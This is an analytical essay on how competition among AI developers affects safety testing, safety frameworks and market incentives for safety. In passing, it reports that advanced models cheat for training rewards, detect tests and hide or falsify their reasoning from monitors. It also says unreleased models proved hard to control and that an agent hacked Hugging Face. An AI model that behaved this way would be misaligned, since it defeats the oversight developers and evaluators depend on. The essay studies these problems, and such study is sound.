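According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the Financial Times spoke to eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing. Some blamed competition for the cuts in testing, saying OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. OpenAI replied that it had automated many of its tests and found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

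Automation can explain how a company runs the same tests faster, but not why it skips some. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes a test in which OpenAI gives a model extra training on a subject such as biology to see how dangerous a determined user could make it. OpenAI had promised such tests but reportedly ran them only on older, less capable models. The tests require special datasets and outside experts, so OpenAI may have skipped them on newer ones to save money as well as time. Staff also complained that they were testing earlier versions of a model rather than the released version, though OpenAI said the two were nearly identical.

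The evaluator METR also had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models that month. It expected that o3 could have scored higher if the testers had put in more effort, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. A rushed test can therefore make a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has given outside evaluators little time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days, or four working weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious faults, but they usually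 cannot design new tests for the model or repeat tests that failed.

Charnock and colleagues also give reasons for short tests that have little to do with rivals. Longer tests cost more because developers must assign staff to supervise the outside evaluators and protect secrets. The model may also change so much in 20 business days that the evaluators' results no longer apply to the version the company releases. But competition may partly explain why developers change their models so quickly and release them so soon afterwards.

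By July 2026, some testers reported having even less time, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* also reports that testers often share a single connection to the model with a cap on its use, so they cannot run large evaluations before the launch. Tests have become more expensive too. The evaluation company EquiStamp wanted to build a harder test of hacking ability, which required unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000-100,000, so 20 would cost $1-2 million before any testing began.

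Pressure to launch is a better explanation for shorter testing periods than the growing tendency of models to cheat on tests or recognise when they are being tested. That tendency makes results less reliable, but a developer that cared only about accurate results would respond by allowing more time. However, the testers who describe the shorter periods have a professional interest in better access.

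Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thinks short tests and limited access have another cause. Companies give testers access voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise says that access depends on the developer's discretion and has rarely begun more than a few weeks before launch. If Chan is right, a law that guaranteed access could give testers more time even if competition stayed just as intense.

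### Evaluators inside the companies

More time before launch would not solve every problem, according to *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) by Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive or work against their developers. Tests of a finished model could not have prevented the Hugging Face hack, because the hack happened much earlier in development. Apollo also argues that safety depends on a company's procedures, such as monitoring every internal use of a model, and that evaluators can hardly check these from outside.

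Developers have begun to let evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and access to internal tools in October 2026, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings from what they publish, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

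Rivalry seems to have encouraged these arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, writes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators the same access as employees, in response to a similar pledge by Anthropic. Mowshowitz welcomes the November agreements but thinks they fall short of that promise.

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff were due to spend four months examining OpenAI's models during training, testing and internal use. In early December, Apollo complained that OpenAI had narrowed the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits could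 prevent Apollo from determining whether OpenAI's models might act against users or whether safeguards would detect this behaviour. The public can at least learn about the disagreement, because OpenAI had agreed to let Apollo describe the conditions and limits of its work.

The reason the two sides disagree about the scope is unclear. Competition could contribute by making developers want to protect secrets as well as release models quickly. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another, and METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer might therefore restrict access to protect its training methods even if it had no launch planned. Confidentiality agreements and separate teams for each company could reduce this concern without limiting what evaluators examine.

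### Missing and late safety reports

Outsiders can judge a company's testing only if it publishes the results. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without the safety report it had published for similar earlier models. CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* reports that the security company SplxAI then ran its own tests and found the model three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow deliberate misuse. OpenAI was under pressure to release models quickly at the time, but a company may also skip a full report because it considers an update too minor. SplxAI's result suggests that even an update can change how safely a model behaves.

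The gaps are much wider among Chinese developers. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 model releases from nine companies and found safety results for only 3.6% of them. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) adds that 31 releases had results for the specific model, but only nine had them by launch, while the other 22 got them after people could already use the model.

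Rivalry could explain the late reports, since companies in a hurry to launch would be likely to leave the paperwork for later. It explains the missing reports less well. The analysis goes back to 2021, before ChatGPT started the present competition, and a company may have tested a model without publishing the results. Publishing takes work and can embarrass the company, so even a developer without close rivals might avoid it unless customers or regulators asked for it. Tencent published its unusually detailed report on Hy4 in autumn 2026, when competition was more intense than ever.

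Independent ratings assess what companies promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses weighted criteria to score developers' safety frameworks, the published policies that set out what safeguards each ability calls for. One framework scored only 10% on third-party vetting of its testing methods. Its developer mentioned seeking advice from outside experts but made no strong commitment to have them check the methods.

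A low score may reflect competition, since a vague promise leaves a company free to move fast. It may also reflect how young the field is. The developer of the same framework has to estimate future effects, some of which the framework describes as "very difficult" to predict given the state of research. A single rating cannot separate these explanations. Yearly ratings using the same criteria could show whether promises weaken when rivals catch up, though they would still measure companies' written promises rather than their actions.

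### What employees fear

Staff see decisions that never appear in published reports. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models, which are far more powerful than the public ones and have been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want companies to stop training new models.

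Much of the difficulty is technical. More capable models are better at earning training rewards by cheating, and the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people who monitor them. A company without competitors would have the same problems if it trained models the same way. But it might rely less on methods that make models more capable but harder to control, or wait for better monitoring before training its next model.

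Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. Several thought their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. These are credible warnings from people with direct knowledge, but they are mostly about what the companies might do next. The sources are anonymous, and the report does not show what share of employees agree with them. Wanting profit also differs from rivalry, since a company with no competitors would still want to earn back the cost of its models.

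The companies have so far kept these models from the public despite the revenue they could bring in, which is evidence that competition doesn't always force a release. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its launches. Anthropic said it might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had already delayed training a model so that it could improve security. It also warned that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A company can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, so withholding it from customers may reduce some risks without slowing the race.

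### How quickly rivals respond

The most convincing field evidence would be a case in which a company changed its plans because of a rival and did less safety work as a result. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) examines a case in which the change of plans, at least, is plausible. A developer that publishes proof of a hazard its model has discovered also reveals that the model can find such hazards, and a competitor may then speed up its own research. Public records cannot establish whether such an announcement by Anthropic changed OpenAI's release schedule.

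There is better evidence that OpenAI responds quickly to news of others' progress. OpenAI says it began a focused effort on the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe moving fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Players in the experiment similarly reacted to a rival's last move. But the OpenAI researchers were reacting to progress rather than carelessness, and nothing in the episode shows that they skipped a safety test.

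Rewarding companies for publishing warnings could lead some to disclose dangers they might otherwise have kept secret, but rivals might also learn from the warnings that a new capability is within reach and hurry to develop it. Reporting confidentially to a regulator could avoid part of this problem, though it would do less to warn the public.

### What experts expect

Many experts are worried about competition, even without conclusive evidence of its effects. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 AI experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, they could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. They gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), tied for highest with dangerous AI capabilities.

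The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics at 16.6% over the next five years if companies and governments continued as they were. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. These thresholds differ greatly in severity, so two experts who gave the same probability may have had different events in mind. The estimate is an average of personal judgements, and nobody can yet check it against a record of past catastrophes.

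The survey also cannot show whether rivalry makes companies less careful, because it defined competitive dynamics as a race in which rapid development increases the chance that developers release unsafe systems. The experts were therefore judging how much harm such a race might do, not whether one was happening. They expected practical measures to help. With these in place, they put the chance of catastrophe from competition at between 5% and 10%, while the chances from dangerous capabilities and four other risks each stayed above 10%.

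## Safety policies that depend on what rivals do

Rivalry can also affect safety through developers' own rules. Several companies' safety frameworks allow weaker safeguards if a rival has already released a similar model with weak ones, so a company could lower its standards without breaking its own policy.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief for the London research nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), looked for such provisions in the frameworks that thirteen organisations had published by October 2025. It found references to rivals' models, some explicit and some implied, at six or more of them.

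| Company | Version | How rivals' models can matter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 (since replaced) | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer's model were as dangerous and lacked comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It may protect a model less strictly if public models with weaker security have similar abilities |
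| Meta | February 2025 | A model is "critical" only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to public research and tools, which might include other models |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's provisions apply to models the companies already consider dangerous. At Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, rivals' models can affect whether a new model counts as dangerous. As rivals release more capable models, a new model adds less to what people can already get, so it may never reach the threshold. Outsiders would find this harder to notice because the company would have no lowered safeguard to announce.

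### Compared with what?

All six companies rely on marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a baseline. This is often sensible, because nobody can estimate the total chance of a rare catastrophe with much confidence, and comparisons are easier. But the result depends on the baseline, which could be a world without AI, the models of an earlier year, the company's own previous model or a competitor's model.

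If a safety policy compares new models with the tools available in a fixed year, rivals' careless releases don't change the baseline. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, a model reaches the second of three risk tiers for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. If the baseline is instead a competitor's latest model, each careless release makes the next model look less risky.

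Other industries also use comparisons, but usually to keep standards up. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing ones. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

Of the six companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI explain their provisions in any detail. Anthropic argued that lowering its safeguards would add little risk if another developer had already released a dangerous model without equivalent ones. OpenAI similarly argued that such a release would limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. None of the companies mentions competitive disadvantage as a reason, though Williams and colleagues suspect it may be one.

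The argument is most convincing for security against theft. A thief gains little by stealing a model's weights if anyone can download an equally capable model for free. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let developers compare their models with open ones when deciding on security. It is less clear whether they may also use the comparison to justify weaker safeguards against a model's harmful behaviour.

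### Judging a rival from outside

OpenAI's clause allows it to weaken its safeguards only if it rigorously confirms what the other developer has done and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

A company that wants to use such a clause therefore has to judge that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would add little risk. Williams and colleagues show how each judgement can go wrong, and note that the companies' frameworks don't explain how staff would make them.

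Developers struggle to judge the abilities of even their own models. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections before establishing whether the model needed them. OpenAI made a more dangerous mistake in 2026, when it did not monitor the unreleased model that hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

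A company knows far less about a competitor's model than about its own. It may have to rely on published test results and press releases, which can be incomplete or exaggerated. If it overestimates what the rival's model can do, it may lower its own safeguards, wrongly believing that the danger already exists, and become the first to release a model that poses that danger.

Safeguards are even harder to compare. Developers keep some of them secret, and a model's answers do not reveal everything its developer did before release. Two companies can also get equally good protection from different methods. Even published figures may not help. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a test of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI used its own set of requests,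 so a competitor whose model refused 85% of a different set could not tell which company had the better protection.

Companies sometimes evaluate models together, which could give them better evidence. Still, a company that wants to launch has an incentive to overestimate the capabilities of a rival's model and underestimate its safeguards, because both errors would make the clause easier to use.

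### When a rival's harm does not replace one's own

Even a company that judged its rival perfectly would have to show that weakening its own safeguards would add little risk. For example, if a rival's model already helps terrorists build biological weapons, a second model that does the same might make no difference, but only if a terrorist knows that the rival's model can help, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing from using both.

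Each condition can fail. A would-be attacker may know only the most famous chatbot, or be unable to run an open-weight model. Two models with different strengths may also be more useful together than either alone.

The argument is much weaker for accidents, because the people at risk are not looking for the least safe model. In an invented example, two developers each have 20 million users a month who ask about their health. Bad advice harms 2 in every million of these users if the model has safeguards, such as training to send people with dangerous symptoms to a doctor, and 10 in every million if it doesn't.

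| Safeguards | Harmed by the first developer's model | Harmed by the second developer's model | Total each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep them | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| The first drops them | 200 | 40 | 240 |
| Both drop them | 200 | 200 | 400 |

When the second developer drops its safeguards, it harms another 160 people a month, as many as the first did. Its users would not have gone to the rival for bad advice, so the rival's lack of safeguards had not put them at risk. The second developer therefore cannot excuse its decision by pointing out that the rival dropped its safeguards first.

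The risk that people lose control of an AI system can also add up across companies. Williams and colleagues give the example of two models that each have a 1% chance of causing such an event. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one event is:

1 - 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 2%

The danger could more than double if systems that escaped exchanged code or strategies and became harder to control.

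### How small exceptions add up

In the health example, the first developer triples the total harm and the second raises it by only two-thirds, although each harms the same number of additional people. With ten developers of the same size, the first to drop its safeguards would raise the total by 40%, and the last by about 9%. A company that compares the risk it adds with the risk already present could therefore call its decision minor, especially if it acts late.

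Williams and colleagues warn that standards could erode gradually in this way, or fall suddenly if one company's defection leads several others to lower their safeguards at once. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer offers some defence, because two companies that both kept it could not repeatedly undercut each other. But both could still lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer, which might have no safety framework at all.

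*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the April 2025 version, supports the promise as better than no public commitment to share evidence, but expresses doubt that OpenAI would keep it. The commentary also suggests that the clause could make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate.

Courts might not accept a rival's behaviour as an excuse. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to that of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine's operator could argue that its own precautions would have changed nothing, yet some courts would hold all of them liable. A developer that adopted a safeguard and later removed it would also struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen the harm. The risk of liability might discourage companies from using the clause, though the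 brief does not offer a full legal analysis.

### Anthropic's policy before and after February 2026

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. Anthropic committed to pausing development and release if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

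The first version of Anthropic's safety policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic broadened the exception in October 2024, saying it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers still thought the commitment to pause was binding.

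Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 24 February 2026. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI researchers Williams and Freund describe it as the policy's most significant update so far.

| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable | No such commitment |
| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Kept, whatever rivals do |
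| Stronger future safeguards | Anthropic's own commitments, with an exception for careless rivals | Partly recast as recommendations to the whole industry |
| Security against theft by states | Required at higher levels | Recommended to the industry |
| Reports | Reports on individual models | Also a risk report every three to six months |
| Plans | Broad standards for higher levels | A public roadmap of specific but non-binding goals |
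| A rival's better safeguards | No promise to match them | A significant effort to match them at similar cost |

Both versions of Anthropic's safety policy depend on what rivals do, but they start from different requirements. The old policy set strict requirements for future models, which Anthropic could relax if rivals did less. Under the new one, Anthropic starts with weaker requirements and will adopt stronger ones if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. The starting point matters because companies know little about each other's safeguards. When the evidence was unclear, the old policy favoured keeping the stricter requirement, while the new one does not firmly commit Anthropic to adopting it.

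If every developer waited for the others to adopt stronger safeguards, none would adopt them. Anthropic's promise to match a rival's better safeguards could help, because it would give Anthropic a reason to follow a company that went first. But Anthropic would need strong evidence that the rival's safeguards worked better, and would not have to match them if they cost much more. It might therefore copy a cheap improvement quickly but not adopt the most expensive security measures.

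The new policy also changes what happens when AI begins to automate AI research. Anthropic had promised that once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, it would explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 drops this threshold and keeps a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018-2024 pace, into one year. If a model reaches that threshold, Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its roadmap, but it only recommends that developers provide a "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely. Anthropic has told investors that it may soon reach this threshold.

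The risk reports cover public models and any internal ones that pose significant additional risks. They must assess both overall and marginal risk and explain why Anthropic decided to go ahead. If it goes ahead partly because its model adds little to the risk from others, its board and the trust that can elect most of the board must both approve the report, so executives alone cannot use rivals' behaviour to justify a decision. An independent reviewer has to examine a report only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic has removed a significant amount of information.

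### The dispute over the change

Anthropic's main argument is that the risk of catastrophe depends on what all frontier developers do. If it slowed down alone, it says, less responsible companies could take the lead, and it would lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit". Gan's model gives this argument some support. In the model, a company that slows down alone achieves only about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would, though that is still considerable. The argument also assumes that Anthropic is safer than whoever would overtake it, and Anthropic is not a neutral judge of that.

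The company's second reason has less to do with rivals. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a high threshold could have led to very expensive safeguards or a pause, so staff had an incentive to conclude that it had not. With fewer automatic consequences, they may find it easier to report the risk honestly, although investors and customers could still react badly to a frank report.

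Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. If Anthropic had kept the commitment and then used its exception, it would have had a reason to argue that the extra risk was small even when the risk was not. They prefer an honest account of what the company will do to a promise it would break. They also value the reports on internal models, which no other frontier developer published in such a structured way.

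The two researchers still have serious concerns. They think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model that poses unacceptable risks, because releasing one without adequate safeguards would have damaged its reputation more under the old promise. A pause would also have alerted governments in a way that a worrying report probably would not. Other developers modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and might weaken them without publishing more in return. Anthropic also still sets most of its own goals and judges its own progress. The researchers suggest it could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of highly capable models. They add that Anthropic should also push harder for regulation if the problem is that no company can act alone.

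Critics outside GovAI were harsher. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited its decision to drop the pause commitment. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, so the total does not show how many objected specifically to the new policy.

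Much of the disagreement is about what the old promise to pause was worth. Dropping it took a real protection from the public only if Anthropic might have paused. The company has since delayed training a model to improve security, so it can evidently hold back without the old commitment, but outsiders now have weaker grounds for objecting if it decides not to.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind has moved slightly the other way. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025 but kept the provision on security, and it still argued that some safeguards benefit society much less unless the whole industry uses them.

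OpenAI added its marginal-risk clause in the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on abilities that could cause severe harm. The framework has two danger levels, High and Critical. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. A model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

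OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and delayed parts of the model's development and release. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating, the first it had given any model, but concluded that its new safeguards were sufficient for release. A safety framework can therefore slow a company even during intense competition. However, the Hugging Face hack had also given OpenAI a strong reason to be careful, so the framework may not fully explain the pause and delays.

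*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised the company in 2025 for not specifying how it would respond to Critical abilities, and for requiring safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" risk without explaining how sure it had to be that they did. OpenAI therefore had to decide much of what was sufficient after it had built the model. It was also unclear who would do this work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which the company disputes.

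By then OpenAI had begun rewriting its safety framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It still used the existing framework to rate Astra in September. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document a frontier model's safety before continuing its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results. OpenAI was still working on a framework for these practices.

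Whether OpenAI keeps the marginal-risk clause in the new version could matter a great deal, because its safeguards have become expensive. Constantin reports that the new monitoring, which aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, adds about 20% to the compute OpenAI needs. With a fixed supply of chips, that would leave room for about 17% less training:

1 - 1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 17%

A rival that skipped the monitoring could use all its chips for training, and OpenAI might then want to reduce its own monitoring. But the monitoring is partly there to stop OpenAI's models from escaping, and a rival's careless release would not make an escape less likely. OpenAI therefore could not honestly use the clause to weaken this protection, however little its competitors did.

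## When competition rewards safety

Safeguards can also help a company win business. A bank that lets an AI agent make payments loses money when the agent makes a mistake, so it should pay more for an agent that makes fewer. Reliability becomes more valuable as customers hand over more work without checking it. If buyers can tell which AI models are safer, a developer that neglects safety will lose customers to a more careful rival. Theoretical models of AI races mostly leave this out because they treat precautions as a cost that brings in no revenue.

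### How customers come to pay for safety

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models this argument as a game. One AI provider sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. The chatbot lowers a firm's costs, but it might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. If it does, the firm loses reputation or pays a penalty, while the provider pays nothing directly.

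The provider first decides how much safety training to give its AI model, and each firm then negotiates an access fee. Next, each firm decides how much safety training to add with its own data. Finally, the firms compete for customers. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is:

cost = a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the number of training examples the provider pays for, and k is the number the firm adds. The cost that would remain after perfect training is a, and b is the extra cost of accidents when there is hardly any training. A higher β means that accidents fall faster as training increases. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, discounts the provider's examples because they are less relevant to the firm's business.

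A firm adds examples until the next one would cost more than it saves. It therefore aims for a total of:

(βbA ÷ λ)^(1 ÷ (1 + β))

A measures how much profit the firm loses when its costs rise, and λ is the price of one example. Suppose that β is 1, ρ is 0.5, λ is $1, and b times A is $1 million. The firm then aims for √1,000,000 = 1,000 examples. If the provider has already trained on 250,000 examples, these are worth as much to each firm as √250,000 = 500 of its own, so each firm adds another 500.

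The provider gains from safety training because it can charge higher fees when firms need to do less themselves. Suppose it has 100 customers, charges them a flat fee equal to half of what its training saves them, and pays 5 cents per training example. It profits most by training on 250,000 examples. Increasing this to a million would cost it another $37,500 and save the firms $50,000, but it would collect only $25,000 of that saving. The firms would be willing to cover the difference together, but each negotiates separately. Tsoy concludes that a provider may invest less in safety than would be best for the industry. In this example the public is no less safe, because the firms do the remaining training themselves at a higher cost.

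### More competition, but between whom?

Competition generally makes the firms invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit, because a safer product attracts customers from rivals, which benefits one firm but not the industry as a whole. In Tsoy's formulas with β = 1, five firms whose products are halfway between unrelated and identical would aim for about 53% more safety training than would maximise their joint profit. But if consumers' gains from the products count as well, the firms' choice is within 4% of the best level, even before counting any harm that accidents do to consumers.

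The effect on the provider is less clear. It invests more in safety when it has more customers, because the same training benefits all of them. But if it charges by use, it invests less when those customers sell closer substitutes. A fee on every sale makes a customer less competitive, so each dollar of fees costs that customer more than a dollar of profit. The provider can therefore recover less of the value of its safety work. Flat subscriptions avoid this problem, but most of Anthropic's revenue comes from services that charge by use.

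More firms also divide the market, so each has fewer sales over which to spread the cost of safety. Total safety training can therefore fall as the first few competitors enter and rise only once there are many.

These findings concern competition among an AI company's customers. When Tsoy adds rival AI providers, firms can negotiate lower fees by threatening to switch, but the amount of safety training stays the same. An open-weight alternative also lowers fees, but firms that actually adopt it generally end up with less safety training in total, because no provider adds more on everyone's behalf.

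The economic model has no release dates, and no firm in it gains by launching first. It describes a separate pressure that can exist alongside a race, so it doesn't refute the models of racing. It covers everyday errors that more data can reduce, but not catastrophes. It also assumes that the firms are alike, that they know how safe the AI is, and that safety training doesn't make the AI less useful.

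Research on ordinary products also gives mixed results. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews studies in which firms compete hard on safety when customers can easily switch, and take too little care when customers cannot. Firms also take less care when buyers cannot see how safe a product is. If safety research has a large fixed cost, more competitors can lead to less research, because each firm sells too little to recover that cost. Much research on frontier models also has large fixed costs.

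### A visible quality, unevenly supplied

One quality that buyers can compare is whether an AI model admits that it doesn't know something. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of this for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields that include health and law. For the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines what it calls the hallucination rate as:

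wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This is the share of questions a model guesses wrongly among those it fails to answer correctly, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of all its answers are wrong. The table combines these results with figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Values marked "about" are calculated from the published rates and scores.

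| AI model | Guessing rate | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | about 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | about 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | about 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | about 57% | 79% | about 12% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | about 65-79% | about 12-21% |

Fable guesses more readily than Opus but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly. The best model depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Of the four models with exact scores, Fable is best if a wrong answer does less than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good. Carbon is best between about three and four times, and Argon is best above that. A company brainstorming product names might reasonably choose Fable, while a pharmacy checking doses might prefer a model that leaves half the questions unanswered.

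Some of the spread may therefore reflect different customers' needs. But OpenAI's guessing rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, while the newer version scored higher overall and cost 20% less. The two rates are not perfectly comparable, because the questions a better-informed model still gets wrong may be harder. Even so, customers evidently did not press OpenAI hard enough to bring the rate down.

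Google has put more effort into reducing hallucinations, or at least had more success. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the model's improvement partly to fewer hallucinations. In late October, however, Google was still offering Argon and Carbon only to selected users, so their low hallucination rates had not yet been tested much in the market.

Public rankings can give developers a reason to improve. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company's main index gives 5% of its weight to not guessing and 10% to accuracy on the same questions. Cutting a guessing rate from 59% to 4% would therefore add almost three points to a model's score, and only one point separated Carbon from Opus in November. A ranking that counted only correct answers would reward guessing, because a lucky guess would raise the score and a wrong one would not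 lower it.

Developers' own figures are harder to use. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it lowered the model's reported hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2%, and its predecessor's from 12.2% to 9.4%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the model's performance. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 50% for the same model. The two tests measure different things, but a buyer who sees only one figure could be badly misled.

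### Do buyers choose by safety record?

Hospitals have more reason than most buyers to care about errors, which can injure patients and lead to lawsuits. But a test of factual recall is a poor guide to how a finished product will handle a hospital's own records. To choose a product by its safety record, a hospital would need error counts from similar hospitals that already use it, collected in the same way for each supplier. Without these counts, it might rely on a well-known brand or a demonstration, neither of which reveals rare mistakes.

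It is unclear from sales figures whether customers reward safety. Anthropic presents itself as a careful developer and sells more to businesses than OpenAI does. Its reputation may have helped, but so did its strength in coding. Its growth also slowed in the quarter when OpenAI's Astra impressed users. This was shortly after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, so the incident apparently did not put many customers off a strong product. But the agents had attacked another company, so OpenAI's customers had little reason of their own to leave.

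Some buyers prefer fewer safeguards. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that would have protected people outside the Pentagon. A clearer test of reputation would be a case where a developer lost business after a safety failure even though its models stayed competitive.

### Recruitment and the race to the top

Few people know how to train frontier models, so developers compete for them as well as for customers. These employees may care about harms that customers ignore. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that products had taken priority over safety. He had helped lead the company's research on controlling future AI systems, and he joined Anthropic the same month. If enough researchers chose employers based on their approach to safety, neglecting it would slow a company down.

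Such moves also leave fewer people to argue for caution at the company that needs it most. Staff who own shares benefit from fast growth. Pay, colleagues and access to compute also influence where people work, so one well-known move is weak evidence of how much safety matters to most staff.

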